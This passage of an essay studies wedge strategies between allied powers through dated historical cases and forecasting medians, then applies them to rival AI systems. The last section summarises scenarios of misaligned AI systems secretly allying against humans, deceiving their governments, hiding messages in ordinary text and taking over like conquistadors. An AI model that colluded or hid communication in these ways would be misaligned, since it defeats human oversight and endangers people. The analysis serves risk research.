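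Wallsh and colleagues reach a similar result from nine cases, six of them Chinese or Russian attempts to divide American alliances since 2013. The two clear successes, Russia with Turkey and the United States with Egypt, both involved rewards. In the three cases where the policy drove the allies closer together, the divider had used coercion. Nine chosen cases can't prove that rewards work better, particularly if governments coerce mainly when they have little to offer. But they suggest that coercion alone is a poor way to keep a split open.

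### Russia and China since the 1990s

The same disagreement now shapes American policy towards Russia and China. They reconciled in 1989 and agreed in 1991 on most of their border, which gave China Zhenbao, the island they had fought over in 1969. Wishnick (2026), in *Russia and China's Grand Strategy*, dates their strategic partnership from 1997. They signed a friendship treaty in 2001 and have extended it, most recently for five years from February 2027. The treaty doesn't oblige either to fight for the other, and Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, has praised it for leaving both sides free. Wishnick finds that the two countries work together against American power where it affects them directly but have different ideas about what should replace it.

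China and Russia grew closer as their relations with Washington got worse. The Russian analysts Dmitri Trenin and Alexander Gabuev described this pattern in ChinaFile's *Is the U.S. Driving China and Russia Together?* (2018). In February 2022 Putin and Xi jointly denounced American "hegemony", and within three weeks Russia invaded Ukraine. FPRI's *Partners or Rivals* (2025) argues that the once distant American threat has become immediate for both countries. In a statement quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *No Limits*, the two governments promised to "tighten coordination" against what they call Washington's dual containment.

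### The case for a "reverse Nixon"

A "reverse Nixon" or "reverse Kissinger" would repeat the opening to China with the roles reversed, drawing Russia away from China. Kissinger told Nixon in February 1972 that in twenty years a wise president would lean towards the Russians against the Chinese. Donald Trump promised in 2024 to "un-unite" Russia and China.

Crawford makes the most careful argument for trying to split Russia from China. Lee (2022), summarising a panel discussion of the study by Wallsh and colleagues, reports that before the invasion Crawford favoured offering Russia concessions over Ukraine and Georgia. Afterwards he thought Russia less important to win over, but still saw compelling reasons to try. He argued that the closer Russia and China get, the more their nuclear forces might work together, and that bad American relations with Russia could make it harder for the United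 States to cooperate with India.

Berke (2026), in *Trump's Reverse Nixon Strategy*, argues that Russia would have reasons to accept. Russia hoped for an equal alliance with China but became the junior partner, and China has delayed a second gas pipeline from Russia for over ten years. In Berke's view, Russia would find access to the European market hard to refuse, and in return would accept less in Ukraine than it has demanded. Berke connects this plan to the six-month waiver for sales of Russian diesel that the US Treasury issued on 9 October 2026, hours after a phone call between Trump and Putin.

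Both writers identify something Russia wants, but Washington can't deliver much of it alone. Most of the Russian state assets that Western governments froze are in Europe, European governments decide whether to buy Russian gas, and Ukraine would have to agree to any settlement unless it was forced to accept one. An American offer may also lapse when the president who made it leaves office. The Asan Forum's *Giving a New Jolt to Strategic Triangle Analysis* (2017) described how Trump tilted towards Russia in his first year while Congress sought to harden policy against it. That summer Congress passed a law limiting his power to lift sanctions.

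Some specialists would court China instead. The Diplomat (2018) reported that Americans who saw Russia as the more immediate danger favoured cooperating with China to weaken Russia, while others considered China the greater threat. Several doubted that either approach would work. After the invasion of Ukraine, Dmitry Gorenburg, who co-wrote the nine-case study, suggested rewarding China for showing some implicit disapproval of Russia's conduct.

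### Whether there is a split to exploit

The most basic objection is that Russia and China are not split today. Stuart Reid, in *The China-Russia Axis*, a 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that Nixon did not have to create the Sino-Soviet quarrel. Today the two countries have no common doctrine to fight over, they agree on resisting American influence, and Xi and Putin appear to like each other, whereas Mao and Khrushchev did not. Brookings' *America's lost advantage in the strategic triangle* (November 2026) also finds that the partnership limits what Washington can gain from differences between Russia and China.

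Russia and China do have real differences. Reid notes that China is pushing Russia out of Central Asia, that Chinese spies try to steal Russian military secrets, and that Russian security officials privately call the Chinese "the enemy". He considers this friction manageable, and so far it has been. American officials were slow to see the Sino-Soviet quarrel, but the two sides were then attacking each other's policies, and nobody has found much of that between Moscow and Beijing today.

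Reid also holds American policy partly responsible for the alignment. Sanctions made Russia depend on China for goods, finance and oil sales, freezing Russian assets encouraged China to reduce its exposure to the dollar, and export controls pushed China towards Russian energy. The growth in trade between Russia and China, from about $147 billion in 2021 to about $240 billion in 2023, supports his argument. *What Does Putin Really Want from America and China?* (Liao, 2026) reports that in 2025 Gazprom for the first time sent more gas to China through its Siberian pipeline than to its European markets beyond the former Soviet Union.

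Sanctions can't explain the whole alignment, because the partnership is at least seventeen years older than the first large sanctions, which followed Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. The gas figure reflects the collapse of sales to Europe as much as growth in China. Removing sanctions might not reverse their effect, since Russian companies have built their trade around Chinese suppliers and buyers.

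Izumikawa's theory suggests instead that pressure on both countries might eventually make Russia ask for more than China will give. Andrew Taffer, who co-wrote the nine-case study, has suggested pressing first and making an offer later, as Washington did with the Sino-Soviet alliance. Nearly five years of war have not produced a break, but Dulles's policy also took several years. The larger difference is that the Soviet Union gave China factories and experts in the 1950s, while China now buys Russian oil and sells Russia manufactured goods, so helping Russia costs China much less than helping China cost the Soviet Union.

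In *Designing Wedge Strategies*, Yin and Papa (2025) examine American choices after the invasion and conclude that Washington needs a wider range of options, especially against loose groups such as BRICS, which includes Russia, China, India and Brazil. Members of such a group have promised one another so little that an outside power can't detach one of them by getting it to break a promise.

### Concessions to both at once

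American policy in late 2026 looks more like an attempt to please both Russia and China than to split them. Drezner (2026), in *So How Is The Concert of Trump Going?*, wrote in September that Washington was at times putting its relationships with both countries ahead of its allies. Defense Priorities has recommended improving relations with both together, which it calls a "double Kissinger".

On 19 November Trump met Xi and Putin in Shenzhen at the three leaders' first summit. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, and their declaration did not mention Ukraine. Daniel Fried, a former American diplomat who coordinated sanctions policy, thought the meeting helped Putin and Xi more than Trump. In *A tale of two meetings* (2026), he noted that Xi met Trump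 at his plane but did not do the same for Putin, and that Xi kept Putin from standing beside him and Trump in a photograph. He also wrote that the diesel deal had gone nowhere, partly because it appeared to break American law.

A joint approach to Russia and China might calm relations. It could also loosen their partnership, which Russia Matters' *The China-Russia Relationship and Threats to Vital US Interests* (2024) expects to last as long as both see the United States as their main adversary. But a joint approach isn't selective accommodation. If Russia gets concessions while staying close to China, it has no reason to move away in return.

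### What keeps a window open after the first step

Secrecy gives the target's partner less time to respond. Germany settled the final terms of its pact with Stalin in about a week, and the British and French delegates were still in Moscow when it was signed. Britain's agreement with Italy, by contrast, was public. Within three weeks Hitler visited Rome and promised to respect the Alpine border, which Italy feared he would challenge after annexing Austria. Secrecy is less useful after the first step, because a target that has publicly changed sides finds it harder to go back.

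The size of the offer matters relative to what the target's current partner can give. Crawford (2022) studies eight wedge attempts around the two world wars in *The Power to Divide* and stresses that the target must also believe the offer. Hitler's offer was believable because his army was about to conquer the land he promised. Once the target has received a large concession, though, it may have little reason to keep cooperating. Russia gained little more from Napoleon after Tilsit and fought him again within five years. Paying in instalments, as Washington has done with annual aid to Egypt since the 1970s, gives the target a reason to stay.

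The target's fear of its former partner probably matters most, since the divider doesn't have to do anything to maintain it. China stayed close to the United States through the 1970s largely because it feared Soviet troops on its border. Nizam Ali of Hyderabad was easier to detach from the alliance of 1780 because he hated Hyder Ali. Stalin had no such fear of Britain in 1941, so nothing delayed their agreement once Germany attacked. Russian officials may distrust China, but while their army is fighting Ukrainians armed by the West, they are unlikely to see China as the more urgent danger.

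When a power tries to split its rivals, its own allies can stop it from making an offer or reduce what it gains. In August 1939 Soviet negotiators asked whether their troops could cross Poland to fight Germany, and Poland, which had a British guarantee, refused. In May 1957 Britain dropped the stricter embargo on China that Dulles wanted to keep. Taffer said in 2022 that American allies and voters would probably reject a settlement in Ukraine that rewarded Russia for breaking with China. The political scientist Andrew Michta warns in ipress.ua's *Трамп хоче відірвати росію від Китаю. Натомість США ризикують втратити Європу* that a summit without Ukraine and Europe would weaken trust in NATO and increase Chinese influence on the continent.

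Germany's 1939 pact with the Soviet Union damaged its relations with Japan, its partner in an earlier pact against international communism. Japan was fighting Soviet troops on the Mongolian border when Hitler came to terms with Stalin without consulting it. The Japanese cabinet resigned five days later. In April 1941 Japan signed its own neutrality pact with Moscow, and when Germany invaded the Soviet Union that June, Japan did not join in.

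## Turning a handful of cases into a base rate

Germany's pact with Stalin kept Britain and the Soviet Union apart for nearly two years, while the Balkan allies of 1913 were open to attack for only 42 days. Anyone planning for the next split needs to know which length is more typical. Sixteen splits since 1481 have usable dates for when they opened, were first exploited and closed. We can calculate medians from these cases, but the sample is too small for them to be very reliable.

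### Sixteen dated splits

The table uses the lenient rule for Yugoslavia, and dates the Sino-Soviet split from Khrushchev's 1956 speech and the quarrel at Vienna from Talleyrand's arrival. In four cases nobody has dated recognition separately, so the whole delay appears under A. The table omits the Bengal coup of 1757 because the Company's victory itself ended the split. It lists the estrangement of Austria and Russia once, with those who first exploited it as the third party.

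| Split (third party) | Kind | W | R | A | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union (United States) | Allies | 6.9 years | 2 days | 233 days | 6.3 years |
| China and the Soviet Union (United States) | Allies | 33.2 years | 5.9 years | 9.5 years | 17.9 years |
| Allies of 1814 (France) | Allies | About 140 days | – | 102 days | About 38 days |
| Balkan League (Ottomans) | Allies | 42 days | – | 13 days | 29 days |
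| Afghan parties (Taliban) | Allies | 4.5 years | – | 2.5 years | 1.9 years |
| France and Prussia, 1756 (Austria) | Change of side | 7.1 years | About 3 weeks | About 12 weeks | 6.8 years |
| Russia and Austria, 1762 (Prussia) | Change of side | 185 days | About 14 days | 106 days | 65 days |
| Prussia leaves at Basel (France) | Change of side | 11.5 years | None | 5 months | 11.1 years |
| Austria leaves at Campo Formio (France) | Change of side | 1.4 years | None | 7 months | 10 months |
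| Austria leaves at Pressburg (France) | Change of side | 3.3 years | None | 6½ months | 2.7 years |
| Russia leaves at Tilsit (France) | Change of side | 5.0 years | None | 103 days | 4.7 years |
| Austria and Russia, 1854 (France and Piedmont) | Change of side | 19.0 years | 1.9 years | 3 years | 14.1 years |
| Silesia (Prussia) | Succession | 8.0 years | 6 days | 51 days | 7.8 years |
| Peru (Spain) | Succession | About 9 years | About 5 years | 6 months | 3.5 years |
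| Cem Sultan (Knights of St John) | Succession | 13.8 years | 1.2 years | 8 months | 12 years |
| Hyderabad and the Carnatic (French Company) | Succession | 4.0 years | – | 1.2 years | 2.9 years |

The medians, with the ranges for the windows, are as follows.

| Kind of split | Cases | Median W (range) | Median R + A | Median U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrels between allies | 5 | 4.5 years (42 days to 33 years) | 8 months | 1.9 years |
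| Changes of side | 7 | 5.0 years (185 days to 19 years) | 5 months | 4.7 years |
| Disputed successions | 4 | 8.5 years (4 to 14 years) | 1.5 years | 5.7 years |
| All | 16 | 5.9 years (42 days to 33 years) | 7 months | 4.1 years |

A different case falls in the middle of each column, so subtracting the median delay from the median W does not give the median U. Across all sixteen cases, the delay ranges from 13 days to 15 years and the remaining time from 29 days to almost 18 years.

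Twelve cases have separate dates for recognition and action. Their median recognition delay is about ten days, and their median action delay is about six months. But four of the recognition delays are zero because France itself signed the treaty that opened the split. Without those four, the median recognition delay is nearly eight months.

### How far one choice moves the result

Dropping any one of the eight longest cases changes the overall median window to 5.0 years, and dropping any one of the eight shortest changes it to 6.9. The medians for each kind of split are much less stable. Without the Sino-Soviet split, the median for quarrels between allies falls from 4.5 years to 2.4.

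Changing a coding rule can matter more. If a disputed succession counts as closed as soon as one claimant is beaten or gives up, the window in Peru ends with Huáscar's capture in 1532, Cem's ends with his second defeat in 1482, and the one over Silesia ends when Bavaria dropped its claims in 1745. The median for successions falls by half, to a little over four years, and the overall median falls to 4.5. Pizarro and the Knights, two of the most famous successes in the table, would then have acted at least seven months after the split closed and profited from its aftermath.

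The cases are not independent either. France's four separate peaces belong to one long war, and Frederick's seizure of Silesia in 1740 led Austria to court France in 1756 and left Prussia so exposed in 1762. Counting each of these chains once, at its median length, reduces the sixteen cases to eleven. The median window hardly changes, at about seven years, but it rests on less evidence.

### Why famous cases look long

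In all sixteen cases the outsider acted before the window closed, because the table includes only splits that have a date of first use.

Choosing cases because they had the result of interest is called selection on the outcome. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes tested how it affects well-known arguments, beginning with the claim that repressing labour helps poor countries grow. Scholars had based this claim on fast growers such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, which all kept their workers under tight control. When Geddes added the slow growers, which repressed labour just as often, the relationship disappeared.

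Geddes also tested Theda Skocpol's argument, based mainly on France, Russia and China, that foreign military threats help to cause revolutions. In Latin American countries with the social structure Skocpol thought necessary, Geddes found seven lost wars that were not followed by a revolution within twenty years, and only one that fitted the argument, Bolivia's defeat in 1935.

It would be the same mistake to conclude from Frederick and Pizarro that preparation brings success in exploiting splits. Both had soldiers ready before they knew of a split, but nobody has counted the rulers who kept an army ready for a quarrel that never came, or that ended before they could march.

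Geddes's last example is about choosing an end date. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that Chile would learn to control inflation, but his data stopped in 1961, after two unusually good years, and inflation soon rose again. A historian who dates the end of the Soviet-Yugoslav quarrel to the declaration of June 1955 takes a similar risk, because the two governments were quarrelling again the next year.

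The bias makes splits look longer than they were, because quarrels that ended within weeks are the most likely to be missing. Only three of the sixteen windows lasted less than a year. Adding eleven forgotten windows of that length, spread over five centuries, would bring the median below one year.

Long splits also give more outsiders time to notice and prepare. If a split's chance of entering the record were exactly proportional to its length, weighting each case by 1/W would correct for this. The Balkan split would then outweigh the other fifteen together, and the median would be 42 days. That assumption is too strong, since outsiders didn't need years to notice Bulgaria's attack. Still, the median for all splits is probably well below six years.

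### An opening hardly used: Moscow in 1953

Stalin died on 5 March 1953 without a clear successor. On 11 March, the US National Security Council met to discuss how to respond. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 136th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records that C. D. Jackson, Eisenhower's adviser on psychological warfare, called it the greatest opportunity in many years to seize the initiative. He wanted the president to give a speech within days and propose a meeting of the American, Soviet, British and French foreign ministers.

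John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, agreed there was an opportunity, mainly to encourage nationalism in Moscow's satellites. But he compared the Soviet leaders to a family at a funeral and thought it might be better to wait until they had read the will. Moving too soon could unite them. It could also divide the West, because putting German unity on the agenda would wreck the plan for a joint European army. The night before, *Memorandum by the Administrative Assistant to the President (Hughes) to the President* had summarised the diplomats' case for delay. The diplomats expected fear to hold the new leaders together for some weeks or months, and thought American silence would strain the leaders' nerves more than any proposal.

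The council ordered a speech, and on 16 April, 42 days after Stalin's death, Eisenhower challenged the new leaders to give up Stalin's methods (*Chance for Peace*, 1953). The Psychological Strategy Board's *Plan for Psychological Exploitation of Stalin's Death* (1953) received final approval a week later. On 11 May Prime Minister Winston Churchill called for a conference "on the highest level" and "without long delay" (Hansard, 1953). He hoped for a settlement and did not want Western policy to interrupt what might be a healthy change inside Russia. White finds some progress in East-West talks in 1954 and 1955, but the heads of government did not meet until July 1955.

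By then Lavrenty Beria, the security chief and one of the main contenders for power in Moscow, had been arrested. History Daily (2023) dates the arrest to 26 June 1953, 113 days after Stalin's death. The diplomats had been right that divisions would appear within months, but Washington had nothing ready to exploit them. If the split lasted until Georgy Malenkov, Stalin's immediate successor as premier, lost that post in February 1955, the window was almost two years. Even that may have been too short. Ullrich (2014), in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation and Leadership Change in the Soviet Union, 1953-56*, argues that Eisenhower and Dulles continued to see the new leaders as Stalinists until 1956.

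Historians disagree about whether there was anything to gain. The Journal of Cold War Studies' *The Cold War after Stalin's Death* cites research by Mark Kramer on how fast Soviet foreign policy changed that spring. At a meeting of historians, Vojtech Mastny replied that Stalin's successors were too insecure to risk better relations with the West, yet not insecure enough to need them (Urschel 2003, *The Death of Stalin*). This case is probably best recorded as a 113-day window that was not used effectively, or as zero days if Mastny is right.

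### An opening that did not exist: Berlin in April 1945

Franklin Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, when Soviet troops were about to attack Berlin. According to *The Psychopathic God*, Hitler's circle celebrated with champagne because his death reminded them of Empress Elizabeth's in 1762, which had saved Frederick the Great. Hitler's propaganda minister, Goebbels, had already used Frederick's recovery to argue that Germany could still win, in a radio speech on 28 February (Goebbels 1945). Roosevelt had been ill for some time, so his death surprised few people (Phillips 2025, *Eighty years ago this week Roosevelt's death inspires deluded hopes in Berlin*).

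German leaders had been looking for a split before he died. A wartime Allied account reproduced by the Sons of Liberty Museum describes an approach in March through the British embassy in Stockholm, which the Allies rejected. In late April Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, tried again through the Swedish count Folke Bernadotte, offering to surrender on the western front only. Bernadotte's memoir, *The curtain falls*, reports that the answer from Harry Truman, the new president, reached Stockholm on 26 April and required Germany to surrender on every front, to the Soviet Union as well as to Britain and the United States.

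Within fourteen days, it was clear that Roosevelt's death had not opened a split among the Allies that Germany could exploit. Truman kept to Roosevelt's terms, whereas the new tsar in 1762 had idolised Frederick the Great. The Allies did fall out, but only ten months after Germany surrendered, when there was no German government left to benefit.

False hopes belong in the calculation because an outsider who thinks a split has opened can't yet know whether it is real. Adding Berlin, with a window of zero, and Moscow, with 113 days, lowers the median window from 5.9 years to 4.7 and the median remaining time from 4.1 years to 3.2. Five of the eighteen windows now last less than a year. These two cases don't cover every missed or imaginary opening, so even the lower medians are probably too high.

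### Which class a split belongs to

Forecasting from a table like this is called reference class forecasting. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) traces it to work that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. The forecaster takes an outside view, starting from how past cases turned out, rather than an inside view, which builds a forecast from the details of the current quarrel, such as who hates whom.

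*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) illustrates the difference with Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done, and he recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team took eight years. The expert's answer was useful partly because it included the teams that had given up.

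*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) describes the first practical use of the method, which was to forecast the costs of large transport projects. Flyvbjerg blames bad forecasts on optimism and on planners who deliberately mislead, and forecasting from past results avoids both. But even a little-used railway has a budget and a final cost, while a split that nobody exploited may leave no record.

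Every event belongs to many classes with different base rates, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every major interpretation of probability faces this problem, and that a probability makes sense only relative to some condition.

The crisis of 1762 was both a change of side and a succession, and counting it as a succession raises the median for changes of side from 5.0 years to 6.0. Classification is a bigger problem for quarrels between allies, because their median of 4.5 years combines two very different groups. The three victorious coalitions had a median window of about 140 days, while the two Communist quarrels lasted 7 and 33 years. In April 1945, leaders in Berlin made the worst possible choice of reference class by relying on one with a single member.

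A narrower reference class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer cases. Because the table has so few cases, it is safer to start with all of them, compare the base rates of two or three plausible classes, and widen the forecast range to reflect how much those rates differ.

### How wide the range should be

If the eleven independent cases were a random sample, each would have an even chance of being shorter than the true median. The true median would fall outside the range from the third shortest case to the third longest only if at least nine of the eleven were on the same side of it, which has a 6.5 percent chance. That range is 4 to 14 years, so even on this generous assumption the estimate is uncertain by a factor of more than three.

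The length of a single new split is harder to predict than the median length. Under the same assumption, a new split has only an even chance of lasting between 4 and 14 years, and a one-in-six chance of lasting less than 42 days or more than 33 years.

The sample isn't random, and the missing cases are mostly short. A careful forecaster could therefore estimate that the median newly noticed split stays exploitable for anywhere from a few months to about seven years. For a single split, a reasonable 80 percent range would be from almost no time to about twenty years, with at least a 25 percent chance that the opportunity ends, or turns out never to have existed, within a year.

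## Applying the record to rival AI systems

When governments fall out, an outsider often has months or years to exploit the split. Some writers on AI risk hope that people would get a similar chance if several powerful AI systems had different goals. Their critics expect the systems to reach a settlement that leaves people out.

### Why several systems might be safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein begin with a thought experiment in which each new AI system plans, seeks power, can improve itself, and has a ten percent chance of sharing human values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a ten percent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people may still have some influence over the rest by joining coalitions.

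They also warn that a long war between AI systems could kill people who had no part in it, so they judge having several systems to be safer only if lasting conflict is rare. This limits what people could gain from a split, because the systems would have to stay rivals without fighting, much as the Soviet Union and China did for most of their quarrel.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives other reasons to prefer several systems. A single organisation in charge of the only powerful AI could make its own values permanent, attract ruthless people to its top jobs and cause a total collapse with one mistake. But the essay lists constant instability among the risks of having several systems, since any of them might try to take over.

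Several AI systems can be rivals only if the first doesn't destroy the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this using three lengths of time. AT is how long the first system needs to prepare an attack, DT is how long the second needs to prepare a defence, and LT is how far the second lags behind the first. The first system wins if AT < LT + DT. For example, if an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 10 and the lag is 15, the second system is ready on day 25 and survives. If the lag is 25 days, it isn't ready until day 35, which is too late. In one of their examples, the lag is probably months while attack and defence take days, and the probability that a single system wins is at least 92 percent.

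Those probabilities are only examples. The model also assumes that the systems can't avoid a conflict by bargaining, and the critics' case depends on the opposite assumption.

### Why the rivals might settle with each other

Two companies that want to work together can trade or merge. Trading requires them to bargain and enforce contracts. Merging avoids some of that work, but makes it harder for the owners to get managers to serve their interests. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that merging might work much better for AI systems than for companies, because two systems could create a third to act for both. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* later argued that AI systems would probably coordinate much more easily than people do, and could do so on a larger scale.

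*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes the goals that a shared successor to two AI systems might have. If systems A and B score outcomes with the functions u_A and u_B, their successor could maximise w·u_A + (1 − w)·u_B, where w is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects A's bargaining strength. The essay argues that people couldn't join such a deal because they couldn't check the successor's goals. Neither system would have a reason to help them, since another partner would mean a smaller share for each system.

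The essay also explains how an offer from a weak outsider can fail. A tribe caught between two colonial powers offers to help the first trap the second. The two powers meet many times before the tribe next meets the first, and the offer becomes a bargaining chip between them. Eventually the second power learns of the offer and makes the first a better one. Similarly, in 1939 Stalin came to terms with Hitler while Britain and France were still negotiating in Moscow.

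One commenter objected that systems partly on humanity's side would naturally form a coalition around human interests, as the Allies did in the Second World War. The remaining systems would share only an enemy. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because Stalin belonged to the winning coalition and fell out with his partners within ten months of Germany's surrender. The objection also depends on some systems being at least partly on humanity's side.

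*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), is the best-known story of a deal between rival AI systems. In one of its two endings, the American system Agent-5 and its weaker Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, want different things but agree in 2028 to support each other against humans. Each system then urges its own government to arm against the other country, and the buildup puts factories and weapons under AI control. In 2029 the systems propose a peace in which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 serves the goals of the two systems that designed it, though the governments believe it will serve both countries, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

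The replacement happens in stages, so neither system has to trust the other. If one cheated once the successor was running on 30 percent of its machines, it would have to fight those machines as well as its rival. Meanwhile, people would see a dangerous quarrel between two countries and their AI systems, although the systems had already made peace. James Angleton's group at the CIA wrongly thought Moscow and Beijing were staging their quarrel in this way.

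In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), people do better because one system is loyal to them. Two hostile systems combine their operations within weeks and later approach the loyal one, Elara-3, which belongs to an American company. The three agree that the hostile systems will get three-quarters of outer space and that Elara-3 will manage the rest for the United States and its allies.

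These scenarios show how a deal might work, but they are weak evidence that one would happen. Both come from the same group, and the 2026 scenario takes the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* also doesn't fully explain why Agent-5 would share its gains with a much weaker rival.

### How much faster the rivals could move

Suppose that rival AI systems quarrel and make peace s times faster than governments do, while people notice and act at their usual pace. The window shrinks from W to W/s, but people's delay is still R + A. They can use the opening only if W/s is greater than R + A, which means that

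s < W / (R + A)

The table shows this limit for three splits. It dates the Sino-Soviet split from the Soviet Union's withdrawal of its experts, and the first use of that split from Nixon's visit. For Yugoslavia, the first use is the American loan of September 1949.

| Split | Opening | First use | Closing | Delay (R + A) | Window (W) | Limit on s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and the Soviet Union | July 1960 | February 1972 | May 1989 | 11 years 7 months | 28 years 10 months | About 2.5 |
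| Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union | June 1948 | September 1949 | June 1955 | 14 months | 6 years 11 months | About 6 |
| Silesia | October 1740 | December 1740 | October 1748 | 57 days | 8 years | About 51 |

If China and the Soviet Union had fallen out and reconciled three times faster, Nixon would have arrived too late to exploit the split, but Frederick could still have used his opening even if it had closed fifty times faster.

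This is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody has measured s. The limits also depend on the choice of dates. For Yugoslavia, the limit is almost 11 if the loosening of export controls counts as the first use, but only about 2 under the strict rule, which dates the first use from a military agreement.

The formula gives a median limit between 3 and 4 for the sixteen dated splits, using the same dates as for their medians. The next table shows how many of these splits an outsider could still have used at higher speeds.

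| Speed-up (s) | Splits still usable, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 3 |
| 60 | 0 |

Even these counts are too hopeful, because the list leaves out splits that closed before anyone acted.

In *AI 2027*, AI researchers work 60 times as fast as humans. By mid-2028 in the scenario, a century passes inside the Agent-5 collective in six months, a speed-up of 200. The median window of 5.9 years would shrink to 36 days at 60 times human speed and to 11 days at 200 times. But a system can think much faster than it can change its position in the world. Even in *AI 2027*, the two systems don't begin replacing themselves with Consensus-1 until 2029.

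People might become faster too. If AI advisers or pre-agreed plans cut their delay to a tenth, every limit in the first table would be ten times higher.

### What would not speed up

Some parts of a split would still move at a human pace. If g is the fraction of the window that they take up, the window becomes

gW + (1 − g)W/s

However large s gets, the window never becomes shorter than gW, so people can use the opening at any speed if g is greater than (R + A)/W. That threshold is 40 percent for the Sino-Soviet split, 17 percent for Yugoslavia and 2 percent for Silesia. If a quarter of the Yugoslav window had kept its human pace while the rest went 60 times faster, the window would have lasted about 22 months, leaving nearly eight months after the American loan. If all of it had gone 60 times faster, it would have lasted six weeks.

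Quarrels between the companies or states that own the AI systems are the part of a split most likely to stay slow to resolve. Companies settle disputes through contracts and courts, and governments need elections, cabinets and treaties. Two systems might reach an agreement in an hour, but they couldn't carry it out openly while their owners were hostile. The owners' hostility keeps the split exploitable only as long as they control what their systems do. In *AI 2027*, the owners' rivalry delays the public peace but doesn't prevent the systems' secret agreement.

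Making the hardware for a deal would also take time. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the deal requires new chips that can run only Consensus-1, and making enough of them takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments enforce the deal by shutting down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and inspecting the rest, and it could collapse at any time. Devices fitted to the servers then let inspectors check that nobody is training new systems, and the data centres gradually reopen.

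### Promises that software can check

States often stay apart because they don't believe each other's promises. Computer programs might solve this problem by reading each other's code, an idea the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz named program equilibrium in 2004.

In a Prisoners' Dilemma played only once, two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Ordinary players both cheat, because cheating earns each of them more points whatever the other does.

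Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing. One possible program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and cheats otherwise. If both players choose this program, each gets 3 points. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program cheats, and the player who switched gets at most 1 point. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is stable without trust, repeated play or a court.

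*Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes work by Andrew Critch and colleagues on programs that read each other's code and cooperate once they can verify how the other will respond. If rival AI systems could do this despite their different designs and code, they could end a quarrel without the long rounds of mutual testing that China and the Soviet Union went through in the 1980s. This would shorten the time in which others could exploit their split.

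Today's AI systems are neural networks, though, and their behavior depends on billions of numerical weights rather than readable instructions. Having another system's weights doesn't make it easy to predict whether that system will keep a promise, just as a brain scan wouldn't settle that question about a person. Each system would also need to know that the weights it inspected were the ones running.

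Verification could help people as well. An AI system that could prove what it would do could make a believable promise to people, if they had tools they trusted to check the proof. But people couldn't give the same kind of proof in return, so two AI systems would still find it easier to make a deal with each other than with people.

### Copies, hidden messages and weak outsiders

A developer can run hundreds of thousands of copies of one model. If the copies have the same goals, they count as one party, and an outsider can't set them against each other. Counting the running systems therefore overstates the number of possible splits. A lasting division is most likely between models that different developers trained for different purposes. Copies may still act differently if they have different information or instructions, but more information could quickly end such a disagreement.

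Messages between AI systems could help people recognize a split much sooner or delay them much longer. If people can record and read everything the systems send each other, they might notice a quarrel within hours. But the letters that the CIA obtained in 1960 didn't immediately convince senior officials of the Sino-Soviet split, so readable messages wouldn't remove the whole delay.

*A Common-Sense Case* suggests that AI systems could hide messages in ordinary text through small choices of wording that only another such system would notice. It also suggests, more speculatively, that two systems that reason alike could predict each other's choices and cooperate without communicating. Either would lengthen the recognition delay, and the second would leave no message to find.

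People may also be weaker than every rival. Simmel's argument that a small addition can decide a contest between equals would still apply if people controlled something the systems needed, such as electricity or chips. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, American computing power helps Elara-3 catch up with systems that were ahead of it. But a system that accepted human help could turn on its helpers after winning, as the Spanish turned on their allies in Mexico and Peru. In the historical cases, most third parties that did well had an army to protect their gains. Weakness might not shorten the time people had to exploit a split, but it would reduce what they could gain in that time.

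### The conquistadors and the divided natives

All this makes humans the third party, looking for a split among the AI systems. Kokotajlo's 2020 essay on three European conquerors reverses the roles, so that AI is the third party and the split is among humans. Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean were newcomers who exploited divisions among the people already there. Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later, he made his final attack on the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Afonso seized important ports for Portugal, usually with about a thousand soldiers.

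Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' success to a modest lead in technology combined with skill in strategy and diplomacy. He concludes that an AI system with a similar lead might take over without vast resources. In this comparison, humans are in the position of the divided natives.

The Spanish conquerors also fought among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a larger Spanish force that came to arrest him, and Pizarro's men later fought a civil war. Kokotajlo suggests that no local ruler exploited these splits because the Spanish were presumably "united in the ways that mattered". He expects AI systems to compete with each other while staying united in the same way.

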